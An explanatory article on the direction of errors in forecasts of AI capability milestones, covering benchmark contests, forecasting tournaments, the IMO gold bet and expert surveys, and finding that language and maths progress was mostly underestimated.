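# Why forecasts of AI capability milestones tend to err, and in which direction

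## What counts as an error in an AI forecast, and how is its direction measured?

An AI capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do at some future time. For most of the field's history, people made these forecasts informally, with targets too vague to be judged right or wrong. Since 2016, researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have put dates, scores and probabilities on particular achievements, and many of those dates have now passed. Some forecasts concern a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare results over time. Others concern when AI will reach a *milestone*, a stated achievement such as a gold medal score at a mathematics olympiad. Either kind of forecast is an *underestimate* if progress came faster than forecast (an earlier date, a higher score, a lower cost) and an *overestimate* if it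 came slower.

The direction of an error matters to anyone who plans by forecasts, because predicting a date too early causes different problems from predicting it too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy institute RAND, points out that a policy built around very early dates may prove premature, while waiting for certainty may leave society unprepared. Planners who know only that forecasts are often wrong can do little except prepare for a wider range of dates. If they also know that forecasts tend to predict dates that are too late, they can bring the whole plan forward.

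### The forms a forecast takes, and who makes it

A forecaster can predict the date of an event ("an AI will win olympiad gold in 2027"), a benchmark score on a given date ("the best system will get 60% on this benchmark next June"), or the probability that an event will happen by a given date ("there is a 30% chance of olympiad gold by the end of next year").

People give different forecasts when asked for a date than when asked for a probability, even though the two should agree. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance by 2040 should also name 2040 as the year by which it is as likely as not. The organisers of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll of AI researchers, asked half their respondents for the year at which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability at a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts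 of AI timelines?*, found that questions with fixed years systematically drew later predictions. One question asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among respondents asked for the year at which this would be 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years away. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Wording alone can therefore shift a forecast by about as much as the errors we want to measure.

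The main sources of forecasts include surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms. Surveys collect the views of people who build or study AI, who know the technology but mostly have no record of forecasting well. Tournaments give invited participants a fixed list of questions and score the answers afterwards. The participants often include *superforecasters*, who are usually generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let large numbers of people post and revise predictions, and reward accuracy with points or market winnings. Platform questions must be possible to resolve clearly, which tends to make the milestones narrower. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes platform dates for human-level AI earlier than survey dates, since a narrower milestone is easier to reach.

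The remaining source of forecasts is models and scenarios. A modeller takes measured trends, such as the growth of computing power used to train AI, adds assumptions about how much a milestone requires, and calculates a date. Modest changes in those assumptions can move the date by decades. A scenario is a dated story of how events might unfold. It is hard to grade because its writers may offer it as one plausible course rather than their best guess.

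Judging any forecast requires knowing which event the forecaster had in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

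### Signed error, coverage and calibration

The usual summary of a forecast is its median. For a group, the *median forecast* is the middle answer. For one person, it is the value she thinks is as likely to be exceeded as not. The mean is a poor summary because there is no limit to how late a predicted date can be. For the survey question with a median answer of 20 years, the mean was 1,310 years because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

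A median doesn't show how sure forecasters are. To express that, they give a *credible interval*, a range they expect to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Adamczewski urges people who report the survey to give two points on the curve and never the median year alone.

The *signed error* of a forecast is the gap between forecast and outcome, including its direction. For dates and costs, it is the forecast minus the actual value. For scores, it is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error always means an underestimate of progress. A milestone forecast for 2030 that arrives in 2027 has an error of +3 years. How bad that is depends on the *lead time*, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. If the forecast was made in 2020, the error is 30% of the lead time. If it was made in 2026, the forecaster expected the milestone to take four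 years and it took one, so the error is 75% of the lead time.

A single probability is harder to fault. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance and it arrives, the forecast may still have been sound, since she expected such milestones to arrive three times in ten, so error has to be measured over a batch of forecasts. If she gives ten milestones a 30% chance each, she expects three to arrive. If six do, the signed error is 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, an underestimate. Contest organisers often rank people by the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes. Squaring removes the sign, so the ranking shows who was accurate but not whether the others' probabilities were too high or too low.

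A forecaster has good *calibration* if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other probabilities. For intervals, the equivalent test is *coverage*: about 90% of her 90% intervals should contain the outcome. If she gives twenty such intervals, each leaving a 5% chance at either end, she should expect one outcome above its range and one below. If eight outcomes fall outside, four on each side, her ranges were too narrow but her errors did not favor either direction. If all eight fall on the side of faster progress, she was overconfident and also underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, clear questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones.

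### The same miss in percentage points and in months

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 questions. The best AI system scores 20% in January 2023, and the best score then rises five points a month to 80% in January 2024. Progress then slows, as it usually does when the remaining questions are very hard or have faulty answer keys. The best score is 90% in January 2025 and 92% in January 2026. In 2022, three people each forecast the best score for one date.

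| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Actual | Miss in points | Miss in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | January 2024 | 50% | 80% | +30 | 6 months early |
| Ben | January 2026 | 90% | 92% | +2 | 12 months early |
| Carla | July 2023 | 65% | 50% | −15 | 3 months late |

Anna's forecast was far off in points but only half a year off in time, because the best system had reached her 50% in July 2023. Ben was almost exactly right in points but a full year off in time, since the score he expected in January 2026 had already been reached in January 2025. How an error in time converts to an error in points depends on how fast scores are rising. On the steep part of the curve, a small error in time becomes a large error in points, while near the ceiling a large error in time becomes a small error in points.

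Neither unit is the single correct one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. A benchmark ranks systems, but a ten-point gain may be a large advance at one place on the scale and a small one at another.

This weakens claims about the size of a miss far more than claims about its direction. An outcome that was higher than forecast in points is also higher on any other scale that keeps the same order. The direction of an average miss, however, can change with the scale. Ben and Carla together missed by an average of −6.5 points, which makes them overestimators, but by an average of 4.5 months early, which makes them underestimators. Counting how many outcomes landed on each side of the median avoids this problem but treats small and large misses alike.

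### The time horizon

One attempt at a better unit comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. In a three-second task, one picks the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trades run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The METR team then had AI systems attempt each task about eight times, and for each system fitted a curve of this form:

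p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the system's 50% *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon more generally, for any success rate, as the human working time of the tasks that the system completes at that rate.

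The choice of success rate greatly affects the measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, the figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that this gap arises because a system runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. If a system has an 80% chance of completing a task, its chance of completing one three times as long is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, which is close to the measured quarter given the noise in the data. Ord estimated that, at the growth rate of the time, it would take 14 months for newer systems to achieve 80% success on tasks that existing systems completed 50% of the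 time. A forecast that "AI will handle one-hour tasks" can therefore be right at one success rate and off by more than a year at the other.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system works on its own. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares METR's human testers to new hires or freelancers with little knowledge of the project, and cautions that the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

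Lewis's objection still partly applies to this unit. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) also found, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 up or down but barely change the estimated pace of growth. A forecast of the pace can therefore be graded more reliably than a forecast of the level.

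### Grading before the dates have passed

*Early-grading bias* is the distortion that comes from grading forecasts before most of their dates have passed, when early arrivals are visible and late ones are not. Suppose that in 2022 forecasters give ten milestones median dates of 2027, and somebody grades them at the end of 2023. Any milestone that has arrived by then is early, and none can be late yet, so the only errors the grader can find are underestimates of the pace of progress.

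Now suppose that the forecasters had no lean, and that the ten milestones arrive in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, two in 2027, and then one a year from 2028 to 2031. The average error over all ten is zero, but at the end of 2023 the grader sees only one arrival, four years early. At the end of 2025 she sees three, on average three years early. At the end of 2027 she sees six, still more than a year and a half early on average. The apparent lean disappears entirely only in 2031, when all ten have arrived.

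One way to correct this is to wait, and another is to compare the number of milestones reached by the grading date with the number forecasters expected by then. If they gave each milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2023, then one in ten arriving by that date matches their forecast.

Forecasts of a best score have the same weakness when checked early, because a record can rise but not fall. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In early March, with ten months to go, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A new model had been measured at about 12 hours, up from about five, though the 95% confidence interval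 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new record was still only half her median, so she was judging the pace of progress, not the outcome, which will be settled at the end of December. In May METR added a notice that its task suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is well below her median.

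## How did forecasters do on the benchmark questions set in 2021 and 2022?

Questions that fix both the benchmark and the date avoid early-grading bias, because each one is graded on schedule whether progress was fast or slow. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest of such questions. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

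Two of the four benchmarks use written questions. MATH consists of competition problems for strong high school students, without answer choices. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level. Both looked hard at the time. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, computer science undergraduates who tried MATH scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model at its release in January 2021 got about 7%. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, where guessing gives 25% and expert performance in every subject would give about 90%. The other two benchmarks test vision: Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and the robust version of CIFAR-10 tests whether a system still classifies images correctly after an attacker has altered them to fool it.

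Between 60 and 70 people took part, competing for $5,000 per benchmark. Their forecasts on the 2022 questions compared with the results as follows.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Miss in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
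| CIFAR-10, robust | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, told a workshop that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted. Two of the four results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, when only one in ten should have, and both showed faster progress than forecast. The video forecast was slightly low and the robustness forecast slightly high, which is about what one would hope for from competent forecasters. The large errors were all on language benchmarks. The pattern worried Steinhardt because systems were gaining abilities quickly while their resistance to attack improved more slowly than expected.

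### The miss on MATH in years

The crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. AI reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022. A straight line between the 2024 and 2025 forecasts reaches that score around the end of May 2025, 35 months later. The forecasters had expected a wait of almost four years and it took less than eleven months, so the error was about three quarters of the expected wait.

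The size of the error, measured in points, depended on an accident of timing. Google published the record result, from its language model Minerva, on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7% (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). Had Google published a day later, the 2022 question would have closed roughly six points below the forecast, which would have counted as an overestimate of progress on MATH. The error measured in time would hardly have changed, so it is a more stable measure than the 38-point gap.

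The 2021 crowd's forecasts for later years on MATH were also too low. It expected 21% for June 2023, and the result was 69.6%. It expected 52% for June 2025, but a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, six months before the crowd's date. These misses were not new surprises like the Minerva result, because a record score cannot fall and much of each gap already existed in 2022.

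People close to the field seem to have expected even less than the crowd. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems, and he was unsure whether his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. Alexander Wei, then his doctoral student, forecast 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic, as he recalled in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Sarma and colleagues list AI experts alongside the superforecasters who underestimated progress in this experiment. But the evidence on experts in that first year is thin, because hardly any researchers had registered a forecast. It consists of Steinhardt's published remarks, his impression from conversations, and a few recollections.

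### Low pay and a restrictive interface

Steinhardt raised the possibility that the Hypermind forecasters did not try very hard. The average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question, which pays for little research. Hypermind's software also capped the standard deviation of forecasts on some questions, so participants could not express more uncertainty than the cap allowed.

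The cap explains overly narrow intervals well but low medians poorly, because participants could still put the middle of the distribution wherever they liked. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, had complained about the cap when he published his forecasts in 2021, but afterwards he blamed it only in part. He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have landed inside his 90% interval if he had been free to choose any distribution. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, and he called his forecast "quite poor".

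In his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland reports placing first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, a forecasting competition with about 50 professional forecasters in its 2021 season. Yet in the Hypermind contest he had predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of AI.

Steinhardt had also paid for a check. He gave about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he picked for its record and its interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software that put no limit on the shape of the distribution. The 50.3% of June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, which means that it saw only a one-in-four chance of a higher score four years later. Better pay and better software had produced a forecast that was, if anything, further off than the crowd's. (Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, so his own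 miss and the group's are not entirely separate evidence.)

Part of the objection still holds. A forecaster who took part in both the Hypermind contest and a later tournament considered Hypermind's traders less well informed than others. He also recalled that the site plotted the current score next to the question, and he suspected that this pulled ignorant forecasters' estimates down, which could lower the median. Steinhardt later conceded that his recruits had seemed rather weak on AI questions or had put in too little effort, though he again pointed out that AI specialists had been surprised too. One reader of his results noted that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, a precedent that a diligent forecaster might have found. Forecasters who had looked up such cases should at least have given a jump a higher probability.

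### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, as probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores the following June. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the record reached 69.6% (the 41st percentile of his distribution), and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, where the record reached 86.4% (the 66th percentile). The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were very similar but slightly higher, and Steinhardt judged that the crowd had done slightly better than he had.

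Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH and badly again on MMLU, where the result fell far outside their distribution. They had less excuse this time, because their questions stayed open until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt had published his reasoning and singled out their MMLU median of 72.5% as too low. He had calculated that just combining the strengths of two existing Google systems would give 74.2%. The participant in both contests wondered whether some of the Hypermind forecasts were entries from 2021 that nobody had updated.

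Metaculus rewards accuracy mostly with points, so the fact that it did well also counts against the idea that small prizes ruined the first contest. It is harder to say why some forecasts in the second year were better than others. With two questions and one year, a forecaster who was a little lucky looks the same as one who understood the field, and Steinhardt admitted that this applied to him.

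His review of his own reasoning is more informative than the scores. For MATH, he had considered better ways of combining many attempted answers, training on more mathematics, better prompting, and a larger model, and had roughly estimated how much each would help. Most of these improvements happened, though he had expected only some to. He had forgotten that new models would also train on more data. He estimates that the largest single contribution, about 8 points, came from OpenAI training GPT-4 to lay out solutions line by line, which was done purely to make them easier to check. His forecast was close partly because improvements he had not thought of made up for ones that did not happen.

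GPT-4 set the MMLU record. The participant in both contests had known its result many months before OpenAI published it, and stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason. Readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether he should have stayed out. One said that a prediction market should welcome inside knowledge, and another said that anyone with a duty of secrecy must not trade on it. If most people with inside knowledge abstain, a public forecast of a near-term record will lack the best available evidence.

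The result also still depended on which scores were counted. Soon after the 2023 question closed, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One of the dataset's creators replied that such scores should not count, since the original competitions ban calculators. Including them raises the apparent record for the summer of 2023 by about 15 points.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

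The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, collected a larger set of forecasts from June to October 2022, when it asked 169 superforecasters and experts to predict threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

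Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about AI scores or achievements: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a benchmark that tests understanding of long passages), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
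|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

No single forecast by the experts is strong evidence against them. An outcome they gave a 43.5% chance was not very surprising, and events with a 21% or 25% chance are common. The superforecasters' results are harder to excuse, because they gave three of the four outcomes less than a 10% chance.

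The olympiad row is weaker evidence than the others because of early-grading bias. The tournament asked in which year an AI would win gold, so if none had won by mid-2025, the question would still have been open and would not appear in this table. Without that row, the averages rise to 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. Both are still low, especially the superforecasters' average.

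Both groups had been warned about underestimating progress. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results during the tournament as a reason not to do so again. In the opening stage, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, though they later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt attributes the low figure to their failure to predict Minerva, which came out close to the deadline for those first answers. He allows that some forecasters may have run out of time, but still takes the figure as a sign that their intuitions were badly calibrated. The experts may have done better at first simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

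The table also compares small groups, since few AI specialists took part. For instance, only five domain experts and roughly thirty superforecasters answered a question about when general AI would exist.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and two simple algorithms

Both superforecasters and domain experts overestimated progress on two climate technologies, on questions set in the same tournament and over a similar lead time. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. These errors are evidence against the idea that the forecasters, and superforecasters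 in particular, doubt any prediction of rapid change.

This comparison works best for the superforecasters, who are generalists, because hydrogen specialists and AI specialists are usually different people. The superforecasters' forecasts were too low on MATH but 32 times too high on carbon capture, so their error on AI had a more specific cause than a general reluctance to believe in new technology.

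In both AI and climate, the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which brought them closer to the outcome on AI but took them further from it on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI experts may have been more accurate because they understood AI better, or because people tend to be optimistic about their own field and optimistic forecasts happened to be closer to the truth for AI. Four questions are too few to show which explanation is right. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

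Across the whole set of questions, individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. It did somewhat better than the no-change algorithm, though the evidence for that is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

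This result does not extend to AI benchmarks. On MATH, a no-change rule applied just after Minerva would have predicted 50% for every later year, but the record passed 69% within twelve months. The rule did well on average because of questions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, where little changed. A forecaster who had learned from the tournament as a whole to expect little change would have done worse on its AI questions.

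### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives pre-university students six very hard problems over two days. It attracted forecasts from 2021 onward partly because a gold medal is easy to recognise and seemed far away. By one reader's account, the expected wait on Metaculus for an AI gold medal fell from ten years to seven after the Minerva result, but the actual wait was three years.

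In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced systems that had solved five of the six olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Each system scored 35 out of 42, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The olympiad certified Google's score. OpenAI had not entered, but it tested its model on the problems under the same rules as the contestants, with no internet or other tools. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold.

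Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had by then been wrong twice. In 2021 he had forecast a score of 30% on MATH for the month of the announcement. He also recalled, in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that when a colleague asked him in his first week at the company when a model would win gold, he thought 2025 "really unlikely".

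The best-known forecasts of an AI winning gold at the International Math Olympiad come from a bet between Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano announced it in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces his wording. He gave a 4% chance that an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could solve that year's hardest problem, and an 8% chance that it could win gold. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%. Christiano's first estimate, for a loosely worded version of the question, was below 4%. He told traders on Manifold that he raised it after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs.

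The stake was one "bit" of credit, and the arithmetic shows how much a single event can settle. When something happens, the forecaster who gave it the higher probability gains by the ratio of the two probabilities, and one bit stands for a factor of two:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men thought that outcome likely. The gold medal favors Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% over Christiano's 8% by two to one, which is real but modest evidence. By the same formula, the tournament's domain experts, who gave a gold medal an 8.6% chance, gained about 1.9 bits on the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%. Yudkowsky and the experts still thought the result unlikely.

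Some luck also affected the date. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. The medal thus revealed little new ability, and a less favorable set of problems could have delayed it. The systems' 35 points were also just enough for gold, so Christiano would have won the bet if each had scored one point lower.

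## What did surveys of AI researchers predict, and when did the milestones arrive?

Few AI specialists took part in the contests of 2021 and 2022, so we can tell little from those results about how well the people who build AI predict its progress. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides better evidence. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run it four times with almost identical questions, so we can grade the researchers' forecasts and see how they changed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

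### Who answers, and how the answers become a date

Grace invites people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 she added four more and wrote to about 20,000 authors. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), puts the response rate at 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. In 2023 it was 15%.

With so few replies, the results could mislead if the people who answer have different expectations from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes several precautions. The invitation mentions only the future of AI progress, respondents are paid, and in 2023 the organisers looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to answer as the average. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,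 2024) reports that they also expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A sample without this bias would therefore have given slightly earlier dates.

Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions. In 2023, each person judged four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. The question is always when a task will be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Under this definition, AI can reach a milestone before anyone demonstrates it. Graders have to rely on demonstrations, so they will tend to date milestones too late, and they may never date one that no lab cares about.

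A respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to those points, F₁(*t*) for the first respondent, F₂(*t*) for the second and so on, where *t* is the year and F the probability that the task is feasible by then. They then average the curves:

F(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + Fₙ(*t*)) / *n*

The headline forecast is the year in which F(*t*), the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches one half. The average can differ a good deal from the middle respondent's answer. If three researchers give human-level AI by 2040 a chance of 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40%, while the middle answer is 20%. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, preferred the middle answer but had very little confidence that it was the better choice. He also found that the fitted curves are not flexible enough to pass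 through all three of a respondent's points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But these errors hardly change the combined forecast.

### The 2016 forecasts, as they stood in 2023

The 2016 respondents predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. When Alexander graded their median forecasts in 2023, he found six too early and six too late. They had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, which he judged exactly right. The only outcome outside their 90% intervals was that AI had not yet beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure it would do by then.

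The record looks unbiased only because it mixes two kinds of milestone. The six that arrived early all had medians of 2026, so in 2023 they could count as early but not as late. A fairer test uses only the 11 milestones whose median was 2023 or earlier. If the forecasts were unbiased, about half of these should have arrived by their median date. Only two did, the essay and winning at poker. Three more arrived up to a year late. The other six had not arrived when Alexander wrote, though one of them, translating as well as a fluent amateur, was not due until the end of the year.

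Researchers overestimated progress on the milestones they thought were nearest. We would expect some of this from any set of noisy forecasts, because selecting the milestones with the earliest predicted dates also tends to select those whose dates are too early. Still, it is hard to find an underestimate among these milestones.

One of Alexander's tables lists two milestones as achieved, transcribing speech as well as a human and building a 3D model from a video, but another lists both as not achieved. Without these two, the number of milestones that arrived early falls from six to four.

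He graded only the answers to the question of when a milestone would be 50% likely. As with human-level AI, researchers gave later dates when asked for probabilities at fixed years. For example, they said AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes by 2020, but when asked for the chance by 2026, they also said 50%. AI managed it in 2021, about a year later than the first answer and five years earlier than the second. Grading both sets of answers together would change some of his verdicts from late to early.

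### The 2022 forecasts and ChatGPT

Grace repeated the survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. About 6% of the respondents had also taken part in 2016. When Alexander graded this round a year later, nine of the 32 milestones had arrived, all earlier than the median forecast. Eight were early enough to fall outside the 90% interval.

No milestone could have counted as late, because the earliest median forecast on the list, 2024 for Angry Birds, had not yet passed at the time of grading. This early-grading bias does not, however, explain how quickly the nine milestones arrived.

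AI had reached three of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. A poker program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, which respondents expected in 2027. AI learned to sort images into classes and to write code for quicksort, a standard sorting method, in 2021, and respondents expected both in 2025. According to the judges Alexander relied on, five more milestones arrived with ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than four months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. The history essay milestone followed in 2023.

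Predicting future dates for milestones that AI had already reached is odd evidence about forecasting. Grace had kept these milestones so that the survey rounds would match, and a respondent who saw one might reasonably have assumed that it meant something harder than what AI could already do. Alexander uses the ChatGPT milestones to check this explanation. Nobody had publicly reached those yet, so respondents had no reason to read them as trick questions, but they placed them about as far away as the rest. Under the survey's definition of feasible, the right answer was that AI labs could already do these things.

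That leaves 29 milestones still open in the summer of 2022. Six of them arrived within about a year. If the researchers had given each one a 10% chance of arriving so soon, they would have expected about three. Six is a clear miss, but five of the six came from a single product, so they are closer to one surprise than to six. The researchers also predicted the order poorly. Alexander put the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

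### Twelve milestones in December 2026

Of the 32 medians from 2016, 28 have now come due. The table sets a dozen milestones beside the medians from both surveys.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached | Against 2016 | Against 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | On time | Already reached |
| Write Python code for quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years early | Already reached |
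| Learn to sort lists far longer than those in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | 1 year late | 5 years early |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | 4 years early | 10 years early |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | 4 years early | 9 years early |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | On time | 2 years early |
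| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 | 26 years early | 2 years early |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 | At least 40 years early | At least 11 years early |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | At least 3 years late | At most 1 year early |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | At least 1 year late | At most 4 years early |
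| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | At most 3 years early | At most 4 years early |
| Beat the best humans in a 5K race | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 | At most 3 years early | At most 9 years early |

The verdicts on the first six rows are based on Alexander's dates. Some of them involve judgement, since people can disagree about what counts as a good answer to a question with no definite answer.

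The Putnam is a mathematics contest for university students in North America, and most entrants score very low. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The evidence for the theorem milestone is that AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in September 2026. Earlier AI proofs may also have been good enough for a top journal, so AI reached the milestone in 2026 at the latest.

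According to Alexander's grading, AI had done none of the things in the last four rows by 2023, so Angry Birds and laundry missed the median dates forecast in 2016. Angry Birds is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than it looks, because the researchers were forecasting what a leading lab could do if it tried, and a leading lab has little reason to try. Lego and the 5K race had medians of 2026, so the 2016 forecasts for them were at most three years too late and may have been too early.

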